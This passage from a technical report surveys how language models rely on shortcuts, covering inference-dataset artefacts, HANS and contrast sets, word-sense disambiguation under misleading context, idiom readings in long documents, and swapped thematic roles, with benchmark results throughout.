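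New test items gave clearer evidence. The researchers took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses, some in the style of MNLI and some under instructions to avoid its known artefacts. Volunteers checked the labels. Negation words appeared in 39% of the contradictions in MNLI style and in none of the cue-free ones. (The "cues" here are artefacts, which are shortcuts in this report's terms.)

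| Words that remain | R on MNLI-style items | R on cue-free items |
|---|---|---|
| All except nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

When the nouns were deleted, all eight large language models retained more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free items, by between 4 and 25 points. When only nouns and verbs remained, the advantage reversed in all seven models tested that way. No model could have memorised these items, so memorisation cannot explain the difference. The size of the difference is less certain, because there were only 168 items in one style and 148 in the other, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer. The hypothesis-only classifier also scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style items, compared with 54.3% on MNLI itself, so the new items probably exaggerated MNLI's artefacts.

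Even on the cue-free items, the models kept 37% to 57% of their performance after the nouns were deleted. Some of this probably came from the meaning of the remaining words. For example, if one sentence says that a museum opened in 2026 and the other says that it opened in 2019, they still conflict without the word "museum". Numbers do carry part of the answer in ANLI. Deleting only the numbers left the open-weight models with 65% to 71% of their performance on ANLI, compared with at least 96% on MNLI. An item without nouns is therefore not always a cue-absent input.

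Language models can also use background knowledge to make up for deleted text. In BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with supporting passages, a simple classifier could not predict the yes-or-no answers from the wording of the questions. Five language models still kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the passages, probably because they had already learned the biology.

A person who had to label items with the deciding words deleted would also use whatever hints were left, so a model that stays accurate on them is not necessarily making a mistake. Its accuracy shows that a model can score well on the dataset without those words, but not that it ignores them when they are present. On the intact cue-free items, all eight large models scored between 93% and 98%. Testing whether a model follows the causal cue over a shortcut requires items where the two point to different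 labels.

### The same words with a different answer

HANS, the test set on which general pre-training helped BERT and RoBERTa, creates this disagreement through sentence structure. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced it to detect three rules that a model could learn from MNLI, each of which treats a particular kind of overlap as a sign of entailment.

| Rule: the premise entails... | A pair where the rule works | A pair where it fails |
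|---|---|---|
| any hypothesis made from its words (*lexical overlap*) | "The judge was paid by the actor" → "The actor paid the judge" | "The actor was paid by the judge" → "The actor paid the judge" |
| any unbroken run of its words (*subsequence*) | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" → "The lawyer danced" |
| any complete clause or phrase inside it (*constituent*) | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" → "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept" |

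In all three failing pairs, the word overlap still suggests entailment, but the sentence structure or the word "if" rules it out. In the first, the judge paid the actor, and the hypothesis reverses the roles. In the second, the words "the lawyer danced" appear side by side, but the senator danced. In the third, "if" leaves open whether the actor slept.

HANS contains 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates, and half of the pairs are entailed. Researchers used it to test four models trained on MNLI. BERT, the best of them, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it labeled 95% to 99% of the entailed pairs correctly. Its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs was 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, where guessing would give 50%. The other three models scored between 1% and 11% on the non-entailed pairs.

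This split is more informative than a low average because a model following the rules would produce it. A model that always answered "entailment" would produce it too, but could not have scored 84% on MNLI. The sentences are somewhat unnatural, and crowd workers averaged only 76% on them, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so difficulty alone does not explain BERT's one-sided errors.

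BERT's results also varied within each rule. It rejected 39% of the false lexical-overlap inferences from sentences with "and", but none of those that swapped subject and object. Other research had shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects in grammatical tasks, so McCoy and colleagues concluded that the failure came mostly from the training set, MNLI, which had not led the model to use this distinction for inference.

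A high HANS score can be misleading. In an attempt to correct the problem, adding 30,000 pairs from the same templates to BERT's training data raised its HANS score to 100%. Another run left out the entailed passive sentences but kept the non-entailed ones. The model then got every entailed passive wrong, perhaps because it had learned that a passive premise means non-entailment.

Models given ordinary training still fail HANS. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava reported that BERT, trained this way on MNLI, scored 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the non-entailed pairs for the three rules. The best corrective method that preserved its accuracy on entailed pairs raised these scores to 55%, 19% and 35%. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) replaced the sentences with diagrams of their meaning, and found that models trained only on these diagrams predicted "entailment" even more often than models trained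 on text. The diagrams for two sentences with reversed roles share many elements, so the models may still have been able to use overlap as a shortcut.

### Editing real test examples

HANS targets rules that its designers suspected in advance. Contrast sets, which are groups of examples that experts make by editing ordinary test items, can expose errors that nobody predicted. Gardner and colleagues made them for ten datasets in 2020. None was an inference dataset, but several involved a similar comparison between two texts. Most edits took an expert one to three minutes.

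The researchers measured average accuracy on the edited examples and *consistency*, the percentage of sets in which a model got the original and every edited version right. A model that gives the same answer to both examples in a minimal pair with opposite labels scores 50% on accuracy but zero on consistency.

| Dataset | Task | Score on original test (%) | Score on edited examples (%) | Consistency (%) |
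|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | opinion of a film | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | for or against a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | reading with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| English parsing | attaching phrases | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The parsing result shows a shortcut most clearly. The final phrase describes the talks in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but the demanding in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser seldom got both versions right. The researchers infer that it had a fixed preference for linking "with" to one of the two earlier words, regardless of what followed.

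To check whether the edited examples were harder than the originals, the researchers tested one another on four of the datasets. Their scores on IMDb were almost the same before and after the edits (94.3% and 93.9%), and the largest fall on any of the four was 6.8 points. Difficulty therefore explains at most a small part of the models' losses on those datasets. But a failure on a contrast set does not show which feature misled the model unless the tester also records what each edit changed. The scores are historical, since all the models date from 2020 or earlier.

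### Tests on large language models

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, brought several of these methods together in Shortcut Suite. The suite has six kinds of test. For lexical overlap, subsequences and constituents, it uses pairs from HANS. The other three modify MNLI pairs in ways that should leave the label unchanged:

- *Negation*: the tester adds a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis.
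- *Position*: the tester repeats a phrase such as "red is red" five times at different places in the text.
- *Style*: a program rewrites the premise in the language of the Bible, as in "Thou and thy friends are not welcome here".

These last three are invariance tests and do not reverse the causal cue. The table gives accuracy when the models received only an instruction. For the HANS tests, it covers only the pairs where overlap points to the wrong answer. Guessing would give 50% on those and 33% in the other columns.

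| Model | Ordinary MNLI (%) | Lexical overlap (%) | Subsequence (%) | Constituent (%) | Negation (%) | Position (%) | Style (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 54.3 | 67.4 | 70.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 53.1 | 56.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.7 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 52.7 |
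| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 54.6 | 55.4 | 53.8 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 42.1 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 25.4 | 37.7 | 39.3 | 39.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 38.1 | 40.5 | 43.0 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 25.5 | 14.6 | 32.8 | 34.7 | 33.5 |

GPT-4 rejected every false inference based on lexical overlap, a large improvement over BERT, but it still accepted about a quarter of those based on subsequences. Its performance fell most on negation, where it answered "contradiction" more often than before. The extra phrases may explain some of this. One of them, "and history never change", is not a necessary truth, so a hypothesis that once followed from the premise may no longer do so. Automatically rewriting the premises in Biblical style could also have changed their meaning.

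The weaker models' low scores are harder to interpret. ChatGLM3-6B was close to chance on ordinary MNLI. When its prompt included three worked examples, it labelled every HANS pair as entailed. That behaviour fits an overlap rule and a preference for the word "entailment" equally well.

Worked examples also made other models worse on these pairs. With three MNLI examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 61.7% on ordinary items but fell from 40.2% to 9.3% on the constituent pairs. GPT-3 showed a similar pattern on the swapped premises, where worked examples raised accuracy but weakened the response to the causal cue.

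Yuan and colleagues report that asking for step-by-step reasoning notably reduced reliance on shortcuts, but their figures are more mixed. On the constituent pairs, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 94% and LLaMA2-Chat-13B's from 0.8% to 41.7%, while three of the eight models did worse. On subsequences, GPT-4's score fell from 73.5% to 61.3%.

Larger models also relied more on shortcuts when they answered directly, though mainly in the LLaMA family. In the newer LLaMA 3 series, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 11.1% on the constituent pairs and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 40.1%. With step-by-step reasoning, the 70-billion model scored 71.6% and the 8-billion model 68.6%. All these models are now several generations old, so their 2024 scores don't estimate how current systems would perform.

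## Do models pick the right word sense when the context misleads?

*Word sense disambiguation* is the task of choosing which meaning a word has in a given context, as in the "bat" sentences that introduced the causal cue. The task suits the study of shortcuts because the ambiguous word stays the same while the context determines its meaning. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) includes the test sentences "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money." A model can tell the two kinds of bank apart only by using the other words in each sentence. Context words can also mislead a model when one of them usually appears with a different meaning from the one the sentence requires.

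### Words that attract the wrong meaning

Translation exposes word-sense errors because the different meanings of an English word often have different translations. *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks* (Emelin, Titov and Sennrich, 2020) reports that Google Translate mistranslated "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988" into German. It translated "spring" as *Quelle*, a source of water, instead of *Frühling*, the season. The translation was correct when "hot" was removed. The year is the causal cue that "spring" means the season, while "hot" is a shortcut to the wrong meaning.

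The researchers suspected that translation models learn which words tend to appear near each meaning of an ambiguous word and rely on them too heavily. They called any word that occurs with an ambiguous word in the training data an *attractor* of the meaning used there. In a large collection of film subtitles, the most frequent attractors of "spring" included "summer" and "winter" for the season, "hot" and "water" for the water source, and "back" for the device. An attractor's *disambiguation bias* is the strength of its association with a meaning.

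They measured this bias in two ways. One was the raw number of times that the word and the meaning occurred together. The other was *positive pointwise mutual information* (PPMI), which compares that number with what chance would produce. Its usual definition is

PPMI(word, meaning) = the larger of 0 and log [P(word, meaning) ÷ (P(word) × P(meaning))].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "spring" occurs in 1,000 training sentences and that 50 of them also contain "hot".

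| Meaning of "spring" | Sentences | Sentences with "hot" | Expected by chance | Logarithm of the ratio | PPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| season | 700 | 8 | 35 | −1.5 | 0 |
| water source | 200 | 40 | 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| device | 100 | 2 | 5 | −0.9 | 0 |

Both measures link "hot" to the water source, but raw counts also reflect how common each meaning is. If an uninformative word like "the" appeared in half of the sentences for every meaning, its raw count would be 350 for the season and 100 for the water source, while its PPMI would be zero for both.

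The logarithms in the table are related to λ, the amount a shortcut adds to the log-odds of one answer over another. Subtracting one logarithm from the other cancels the word's overall frequency and leaves the logarithm of P("hot" | water source) ÷ P("hot" | season). Using the values before PPMI replaces the negative one with zero, the difference is 1.4 − (−1.5), or about 2.9. On these numbers, "hot" would multiply the odds of the water source against the season by 17.5.

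Emelin and colleagues scored a sentence for a given meaning by averaging the bias of all its words towards that meaning. They then subtracted the correct meaning's score from the highest score among the wrong meanings. A large difference means that the sentence's words are, on average, biased more towards a wrong meaning than towards the correct one.

This difference predicted errors well. The researchers trained six English-to-German models, three on film subtitles and three on data for news translation, with the same three network designs for each. For each model, they paired every sentence in which it mistranslated the ambiguous word with every sentence in which it translated the word correctly. Their correlation measure is the share of pairs in which the mistranslated sentence had the higher score, minus the share in which it had the lower score. With raw counts, the correlation was between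 0.69 and 0.73. If there were no ties, 0.7 would mean the mistranslated sentence had the higher score in 85% of pairs. Sentence length had almost no correlation with errors.

On the 3,000 sentences with the highest scores, the best design translated 77% to 82% of the ambiguous words correctly, compared with up to 96% on randomly chosen sentences. Part of this drop comes from a simpler tendency to prefer common meanings. Another set of 3,000 sentences, chosen because the correct meaning was rare, shared 73% of its sentences with the high-scoring set for subtitles and 64% for news. A model that always chose the most common meaning would therefore fail on many of the same sentences without using their context.

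### Adding one adjective

In a more direct test, Emelin and colleagues made counterfactual examples that changed only the shortcut, by adding or replacing a single adjective. They used only adjectives that had already described the ambiguous word in its original meaning somewhere in the training data, which was meant to exclude nonsense such as a "flying bat" in a sentence about baseball. They also discarded sentences that another language model found much less natural than the original. An attempt counted as successful only if the model had translated the word correctly at first and then switched to the meaning associated with the new adjective. Three of the successes were:

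| Words in the sentence | Added adjective | Meaning before | Meaning after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "worked out all the bugs" | nasty | errors | insects |
| "opens the boot" | large | part of a car | footwear |
| "the newspapers and letters" | different | messages | letters of the alphabet |

From millions of altered sentences, the researchers selected the 10,000 in each domain whose adjectives were most strongly biased towards the wrong meaning. These changed the translation in 4.6% to 24.4% of cases, depending on the model, so a single adjective usually failed to change the meaning. But the selected sentences succeeded up to 4.25 times as often as random ones, which shows that the researchers could use training statistics to find adjectives that mislead the models.

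Greater ambiguity does not seem to explain the successes. Two bilingual judges picked the wrong meaning for 11.2% of the altered sentences and 11.5% of comparable natural ones. They rated the altered sentences slightly less natural, at 3.94 against 4.18 on a five-point scale, though their ratings agreed little with each other.

Models trained on the same data did not all have the same weaknesses. When two models of different designs were trained on the subtitles, only 10% to 18% of the attacks that worked on at least one of them worked on both. For two models of the same design that differed only in their random starting values, the figure was 25%.

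### What a score of 95% measures

Language models have since become much better at choosing word senses. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) introduced lexEN, a corrected version of the standard English test, and reported results for 57 models. The strongest models scored about 95%, with a best score of 95.6%, and the three leading model families were statistically indistinguishable. For years before that, specialised systems had stayed between about 79% and 83% on the older version.

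Each model chooses from a list of meanings taken from WordNet, a large dictionary-like database. The list makes the task easier, and Philippov and colleagues describe the scores as an upper limit on what the models could do without it.

Errors in the answer key had become large enough to affect the ranking, since a model that answers correctly loses a mark when the key is wrong, and two models less than a point apart can change places. To build lexEN, the researchers used a panel of models to flag suspicious items, which three lexicographers then reviewed independently. A change required two of the three to agree. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no defensible answer. Errors that the models did not flag may remain.

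Another limit is that some WordNet senses are so close that experts can't reliably tell them apart. On the hard items, agreement among the three lexicographers was 0.537, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Merging similar senses raised both their agreement and the models' accuracy. A leading model performed at the experts' level under three of the four ways of merging, but significantly below it on the original senses.

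In the related *word-in-context* task, a model sees two sentences containing the same word and decides whether it has the same meaning in both. In one pair, "club" means a sporting or social club in one sentence and a body that makes administrative decisions in the other. The annotators answered "same" because they counted both as an organised group. A model that answered "different" could seem to have misread the context, even though it had understood both sentences and drawn a finer distinction.

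In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a list of possible meanings would help six open-weight models. They gave the models pairs with broad sense distinctions and pairs with fine ones. The table shows average accuracy.

| Distinctions | How the model answered | Without a list of senses (%) | With a list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| broad | directly | 74.9 | 81.0 |
| broad | after explaining its reasoning | 78.5 | 84.9 |
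| fine | directly | 67.7 | 71.9 |
| fine | after explaining its reasoning | 66.8 | 71.4 |

The list raised the average in all four settings, though the smallest Mistral model did worse with the list when explaining its reasoning. Reasoning helped with broad distinctions but not with fine ones, perhaps because a model that looks for differences between two sentences will find some that the annotators ignored. The list also contains information about the word, so it may do more than settle how fine the distinctions should be. None of these contexts was designed to mislead. The result is mainly a reason not to treat every wrong answer about word meaning as evidence of a shortcut.

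High scores need similar care, because a model that follows attractors will usually be right on ordinary text. If 3% of test items had misleading contexts, and a model failed all of them but got 98.5% of the rest right, it would score 95.5%, almost the same as the best on lexEN. The 2020 translation models did show a gap between random and misleading sentences, but the average score on lexEN is not enough to determine whether current models have one.

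In *Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation*, Maru, Conia and colleagues pointed out that earlier systems matched estimated human performance but still made mistakes that no person would. They collected the items that all the specialised systems they tested had missed. Philippov and colleagues report that later large models did much better on those items, even where their overall scores were about the same as the specialised systems'.

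### Sentences built to conflict

*FOOL ME IF YOU CAN!* (Ballout, Dedert and colleagues, 2024) introduces the FOOL dataset, which has four test sets. It uses words with clearly distinct meanings, which avoids most of the difficulty of telling closely related senses apart. Two sets contain ordinary sentences. The other two contain sentences with misleading context associated with the word's other meaning. This context is artificial in one set and realistic in the other.

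The models tested performed worse on the two conflicting sets. GPT-4o did worse on the artificial set than BERT-large and T5-large, two much smaller and older models. Those scores are not directly comparable, because the researchers tested the smaller models by examining their internal representations and GPT-4o by asking it questions. A representation may contain the right meaning even if the model would not use it in an answer. Each model's drop from ordinary to conflicting sentences is better evidence of the effect of misleading context, though the models are from 2024 and earlier.

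A model can also misinterpret a word by attending to the topic of the sentence and ignoring the word itself. *AM2iCo* (2021) reported that on earlier word-in-context datasets, models performed well with only the context or only the target word, much as hypothesis-only classifiers do in natural language inference. To counter this, about a quarter of its examples keep a context but change which word in it is the target. In one, the target changes from "Apollo" to "NASA", so a model that compares only the contexts gives the wrong answer.

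de Sá, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *LANE*, turned this idea into a training method. They marked the target word in each sentence and found that the models' representations hardly changed when the mark moved to another word. Their method adds training pairs made of the same sentence with different words marked, such as "carries" in one copy of "Sound carries well over water" and another word in the other. The correct label for these pairs is "different", so the context alone cannot supply the answer.

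The method changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.4 percentage points across three small models and five datasets. XLM-RoBERTa, for instance, rose from 70.5% to 72.1% on the standard word-in-context test. Models trained with the extra pairs also made up to 20 passes through the data, compared with 10 for the others, so the pairs may not account for all of the gain. If reliance on the topic was a major cause of errors, the method removed only a little of that reliance.

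A model may also represent two meanings of a word similarly without confusing them. In three models that predict text from left to right, Scott and colleagues found that a word's representations in its two meanings became more alike in the late layers, while the models' predictions for the two meanings diverged most. Their models differ in design from those de Sá and colleagues trained, but the result is a reason to prefer testing a model's answers to measuring how similar its representations are.

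When the context leaves a word's meaning open, a model should be less certain. A 2026 shared task asked systems to rate, from 1 to 5, how plausible a given meaning of a word was in a short story. Sumanathilaka, Micallef and colleagues (2026), in *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, sorted the training stories by how closely five human raters agreed and classed nearly half as ambiguous. GPT-4o's ratings followed the human averages fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.75, where 1 means the same ordering. Models matched the human ratings less closely on the ambiguous stories than on the clear ones. A correlation over all the stories cannot show whether a model becomes less certain when someone removes the deciding sentence from a story.

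### A familiar phrase and a distant scene

The most detailed recent test, in *MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026), gives models each passage with and without the part that determines the correct reading. It uses familiar expressions such as "spill the beans", which most readers take figuratively unless something indicates otherwise. In one set, the prompts open differently but all end with the sentence "During the closing shift, Riley spilled the beans." The model must choose whether Riley revealed confidential information or actual beans fell.

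| Opening of the document | Correct reading |
|---|---|
| A warehouse stores sacks of kidney beans, black beans and lentils | Beans fell |
| A team guards confidential plans for a product launch | Riley revealed information |
| A note that favours neither reading | None |

The scene is the causal cue, and the familiar phrase is a shortcut to the figurative reading. Swapping one scene for the other reverses the cue, and using the neutral note removes it. The figurative reading is still possible in the warehouse scene, since the staff there could have secrets too, but two annotators independently chose the intended reading in every English case.

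The researchers inserted neutral text of up to 131,072 tokens (words or pieces of words) between the scene and the final sentence. In a separate prompt, they also asked each model which scene the document had described. This let them distinguish a model that could not find the scene from one that could find it but did not apply it to the phrase.

There were 25 expressions, each with a literal and a figurative case, and seven lengths of inserted text, for a total of 350 comparisons per model. The analysis begins with the answer a model gives when there is no scene. If that default differs from the reading that the scene supports, the comparison is a *conflict case*. Two measures follow:

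override rate = conflict cases answered correctly with the scene ÷ all conflict cases

preservation = non-conflict cases answered correctly with the scene ÷ all non-conflict cases

A model that ignored every scene would have an override rate of 0% and preservation of 100%. Its accuracy would be about 50%, because each expression has one case of each kind. A model that guessed at random would have about the same accuracy, but its override rate and preservation would both be near 50%. The two measures therefore distinguish failures that result in similar accuracy.

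In 175 conflict cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro's default reading of the phrase was wrong for the scene. It identified the scene in 173 of these (98.9%) when asked directly, but chose the correct reading in only 141 (80.6%). In the other 175 cases, where its default was correct, it kept the right answer in 171 (97.7%). Its overall accuracy of 89.1% averages the two groups, so it understates how often the model failed when it had to change its reading.

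| Model | Overall accuracy (%) | Scene identified in conflict cases (%) | Override rate (%) | Preservation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GLM-4.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.9 | 100 | 93.5 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 96.3 | 100 | 92.7 | 100 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 94.9 | 100 | 91.1 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 93.1 | 99.4 | 87.0 | 99.4 |
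| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.1 | 98.9 | 80.6 | 97.7 |

After a correction for testing eight models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro had a statistically significant gap between identifying the scene and using it. The three models with no gap used their providers' default reasoning settings, whereas the researchers switched extended reasoning off for the other five. The three models' perfect scores may therefore reflect reasoning before the answer. The study did not test whether reasoning would close the gap for the other five.

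### When the familiar reading wins

Most errors went in the direction expected from the shortcut. DeepSeek V4 Pro was right in 96.0% of figurative cases and 82.3% of literal ones. "Cold feet" caused the most errors, 19 across all eight models. In all 19, the model had identified the literal scene when asked but still chose the figurative reading, as it had when given no scene.

The familiar phrase rarely determined the answer when the scene came directly before it. With no inserted text, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered every conflict case correctly. With 512 tokens (a few hundred words) between the scene and the phrase, its override rate was 84.6%, and at greater lengths it ranged from 68% to 79%. The rate did not fall steadily as length increased, but each length had only about 25 conflict cases, so one answer changed the rate by about four points.

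Adding text makes the document longer and moves the scene farther from the final sentence. A small trial with Qwen3.6-35B moved the scene closer to that sentence without shortening the document. At 32K tokens, the override rate was 90% with the scene at the start and 70% with it in the middle or near the end. Moving the scene closer did not help at that length, though the trial had only 20 cases per position.

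The model received the question about the scene in a separate prompt, so it might have found the scene in one prompt and missed it in the other. The researchers checked this by asking both questions in the same prompt at 64K and 128K tokens. GLM-5.1 made no errors on either question. DeepSeek V4 Pro identified every scene but chose the right reading in only 90% to 92% of cases, so using separate prompts does not fully explain its gap between the two questions.

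In another version, the inserted text contained 16 hints that supported the wrong reading. This version is the closest to the misleading contexts in the translation study. The table shows the change in accuracy from neutral text, in percentage points, for the models whose accuracy fell.

| Model | Identifying the scene | Choosing the reading |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.7 | −9.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −14.0 | −8.0 |
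| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0 | −6.0 |

The figure for DeepSeek V4 Flash's readings covers only cases where it had identified the scene. Four other models' choice of reading changed by two points or less. The hints had a much larger effect when there was no scene to contradict them, lowering DeepSeek V4 Flash's agreement with the intended reading by 37.8 points. The scene therefore prevented most, but not all, of the hints' effect on that model. Qwen3.6-Plus made no errors with neutral text but made some when the hints were present.

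The study covers only 25 English expressions, chosen because their usual reading is strong, so failure rates on ordinary words in ordinary documents are probably lower. Other expressions might also change the ranking of the models. GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.1 both overrode the usual reading every time in the main set, but on 30 additional expressions they did so in only about 88% of conflict cases, slightly less often than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Human annotators had not checked the answers for these additional cases, so some apparent errors may be faults in the test.

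## Do models track who did what to whom when roles are swapped or unclear?

The meaning of "bat" or "spring" depends on which other words are nearby, but who did what to whom depends on how the words are arranged. Linguists call the parts that participants play in an event *thematic roles*. The *agent* acts, and the *patient* is acted upon. The tiger is the agent in "The tiger punched the panther" and the patient in "The tiger was punched by the panther". It is the grammatical subject of both sentences, so a reader cannot find the agent just by taking the first noun.

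Swapping roles is a strict test of whether a model uses sentence structure (the causal cue) or only word associations (the shortcut). The phrases "which customer the waitress served" and "which waitress the customer served" contain the same words, but their structure reverses who served whom. Because waitresses usually serve customers, the words alone suggest that the waitress did the serving in both. A model that uses only this association cannot tell the two phrases apart.

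BERT failed on such swaps in HANS, but only after training on MNLI. Most of the studies below test models trained only to predict words and measure whether a model assigns the implausible version a lower probability. To succeed, a model has to identify the roles and distinguish plausible arrangements from implausible ones, so a failure could come from either task.

The "reversal curse" is a separate problem that concerns the order of facts in training. A model that has learned "A is the father of B" often fails on "B is the son of A". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure mainly to left-to-right prediction.

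### When one participant is not alive

In 2020, Allyson Ettinger tested which words BERT predicted in sentences with swapped roles, where all the participants were living beings. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024) reports that BERT's predictions changed with the roles, but less reliably than people's. Other researchers later measured the probabilities of the same sentences at BERT's separate layers and found no sensitivity to the swap, so the conclusion depended partly on the measure.

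Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, ran a larger test on five models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. They gave each model pairs of sentences, one plausible and one implausible, and counted a pair as correct if the model assigned the plausible sentence a higher probability. Guessing would give 50%. For people, they compared the two sentences' average plausibility ratings.

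| How the implausible sentence arose | Example | Pairs | People (%) | Models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping a living and a non-living participant | "The laptop bought the teacher" | 128 | 100 | 93–98 |
| Swapping two living participants | "The boy tutored the nanny" | 129 | 95 | 74–84 |
| Swapping two living participants, clearer cases | "The criminal is arresting the cop" | 38 | 100 | 79–89 |
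| Replacing a non-living participant | "The actor won the battle" (for "award") | 395 | 99 | 86–93 |

The human score in the top row is perfect partly because the researchers excluded participants who did not give those sentences clearly different ratings.

Lee and colleagues object that success on the laptop sentences may rest on animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. A model could reject "The laptop bought the teacher" because "bought" needs a living subject. It would still have to identify the laptop as the subject, but would need no finer knowledge of who usually does what. The simplest version of this strategy, preferring whichever sentence mentions the living participant first, would fail on passive sentences such as "The laptop was bought by the teacher", but the models did about as well on passives as on actives.

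The models scored 74% to 84% on pairs of living participants, well above chance, so Lee and colleagues overstate the gap when they describe the models as succeeding only when one participant is non-living. Three of the four simpler systems that Kauf and colleagues tested for comparison did no better than guessing on those pairs.

Both animacy and the strength of the violation seem to contribute to the gap. The laptop sentence describes something impossible, while a boy tutoring a nanny is only unlikely. "The actor won the battle" separates the two factors because it has a living agent and a non-living patient but is also only unlikely. The models averaged 89% on sentences of this kind, compared with 96% on the impossible ones. Accuracy on sentences like the tutoring one rose steadily with model size, though even the largest model stayed 11 points below people.

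Some of the errors are hard to explain as borderline cases. People rated "The craftsman taught the trainee" and "The trainee taught the craftsman" very differently, but only one of the five models preferred the first.

The models' scores also followed the individual words much more closely than people's ratings did. Across sentence pairs, the probabilities of the plausible and swapped versions correlated at between 0.57 and 0.95, while people's ratings of the two versions correlated weakly or negatively. This is not an error in itself, because the models had learned to predict words, and a sentence about a milliner is less probable than one about a teacher whatever the milliner does. But it means that a sentence's probability is not a direct measure of its plausibility, and that comparisons within a pair are better evidence.

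### Swaps between two people

Lee and colleagues removed the animacy difference by using sentences from earlier experiments on human readers, in which the swapped participants were both people. They also shifted the measurement from the whole sentence to the verb. Their measure is *surprisal*, which is high when a model gives a word a low probability:

surprisal(word, context) = −log₂ P(word | context)

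surprisal effect = surprisal(verb, implausible context) − surprisal(verb, plausible context)

In a hypothetical example, a model gives "served" a probability of 8% after "which customer the waitress" and 2% after "which waitress the customer". The effect is the base-2 logarithm of 8 ÷ 2, or 2 bits. A model whose predictions didn't depend on the order of the nouns would give the same probability both times, so the effect would be zero.

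The researchers compared three kinds of change.

| Condition | Items | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped nouns | 120 | "which customer the waitress served" | "which waitress the customer served" |
| Changed verb form | 96 | "The hearty meal was devoured" | "The hearty meal was devouring" |
| Replaced noun | 120 | "which illustrator the author had hired" | "which readers the author had hired" |

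The seven models tested were from the GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa families. The effect was smaller for swapped nouns than for replaced nouns, and the smallest GPT-2 model showed no sensitivity to swaps. Reliance on word associations would produce this pattern, because replacing "illustrator" with "readers" changes the associations, while swapping two nouns does not.

Changing the verb form had by far the largest effect in every model. Like a swap, it alters who does what, since a meal that is "devouring" is the agent. Lee and colleagues suggest that models may store "devoured" and "devouring" as separate vocabulary items, each with its own typical contexts. This comparison is also less clean than the other two because the verb itself differs between versions, so part of the effect may come from how common each form is after "was".

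People have a similar weakness at first. The *N400* is an electrical brain response that researchers think reflects how strongly a reader had predicted a word. In the experiments that supplied these sentences, it differed between plausible and implausible verbs when a noun had been replaced, but was about the same for "served" whether the waitress or the customer was serving. Readers' earliest predictions therefore also depend on the nouns but not on their roles. Changed verb forms produced no early response either. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that people handle both kinds of role change by one process and the models do not.

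The smallest GPT-2 model came closest to this early human response on the role-swapped sentences. The resemblance is a poor defence of the model, because people given time to judge a sentence almost always reach the right reading, as the ratings in Kauf and colleagues' study show.

### Do the models represent the roles?

A weak surprisal effect could mean that a model has confused the two nouns, or that it has identified the subject but does not use that information to predict the verb. To distinguish between these explanations, Lee and colleagues examined the models' *attention heads*, components that determine how much each word's representation draws on each of the other words. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the head they selected gave the subject 53% of the verb's attention on average and the object 18% or 19%, and the swap made almost no difference. In the largest RoBERTa model, the subject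 received about 70% and the object about 5%.

This result favours the second explanation only weakly. The researchers selected each head because it gave the most attention to the subject, and they did not test whether the model's predictions depended on that head.

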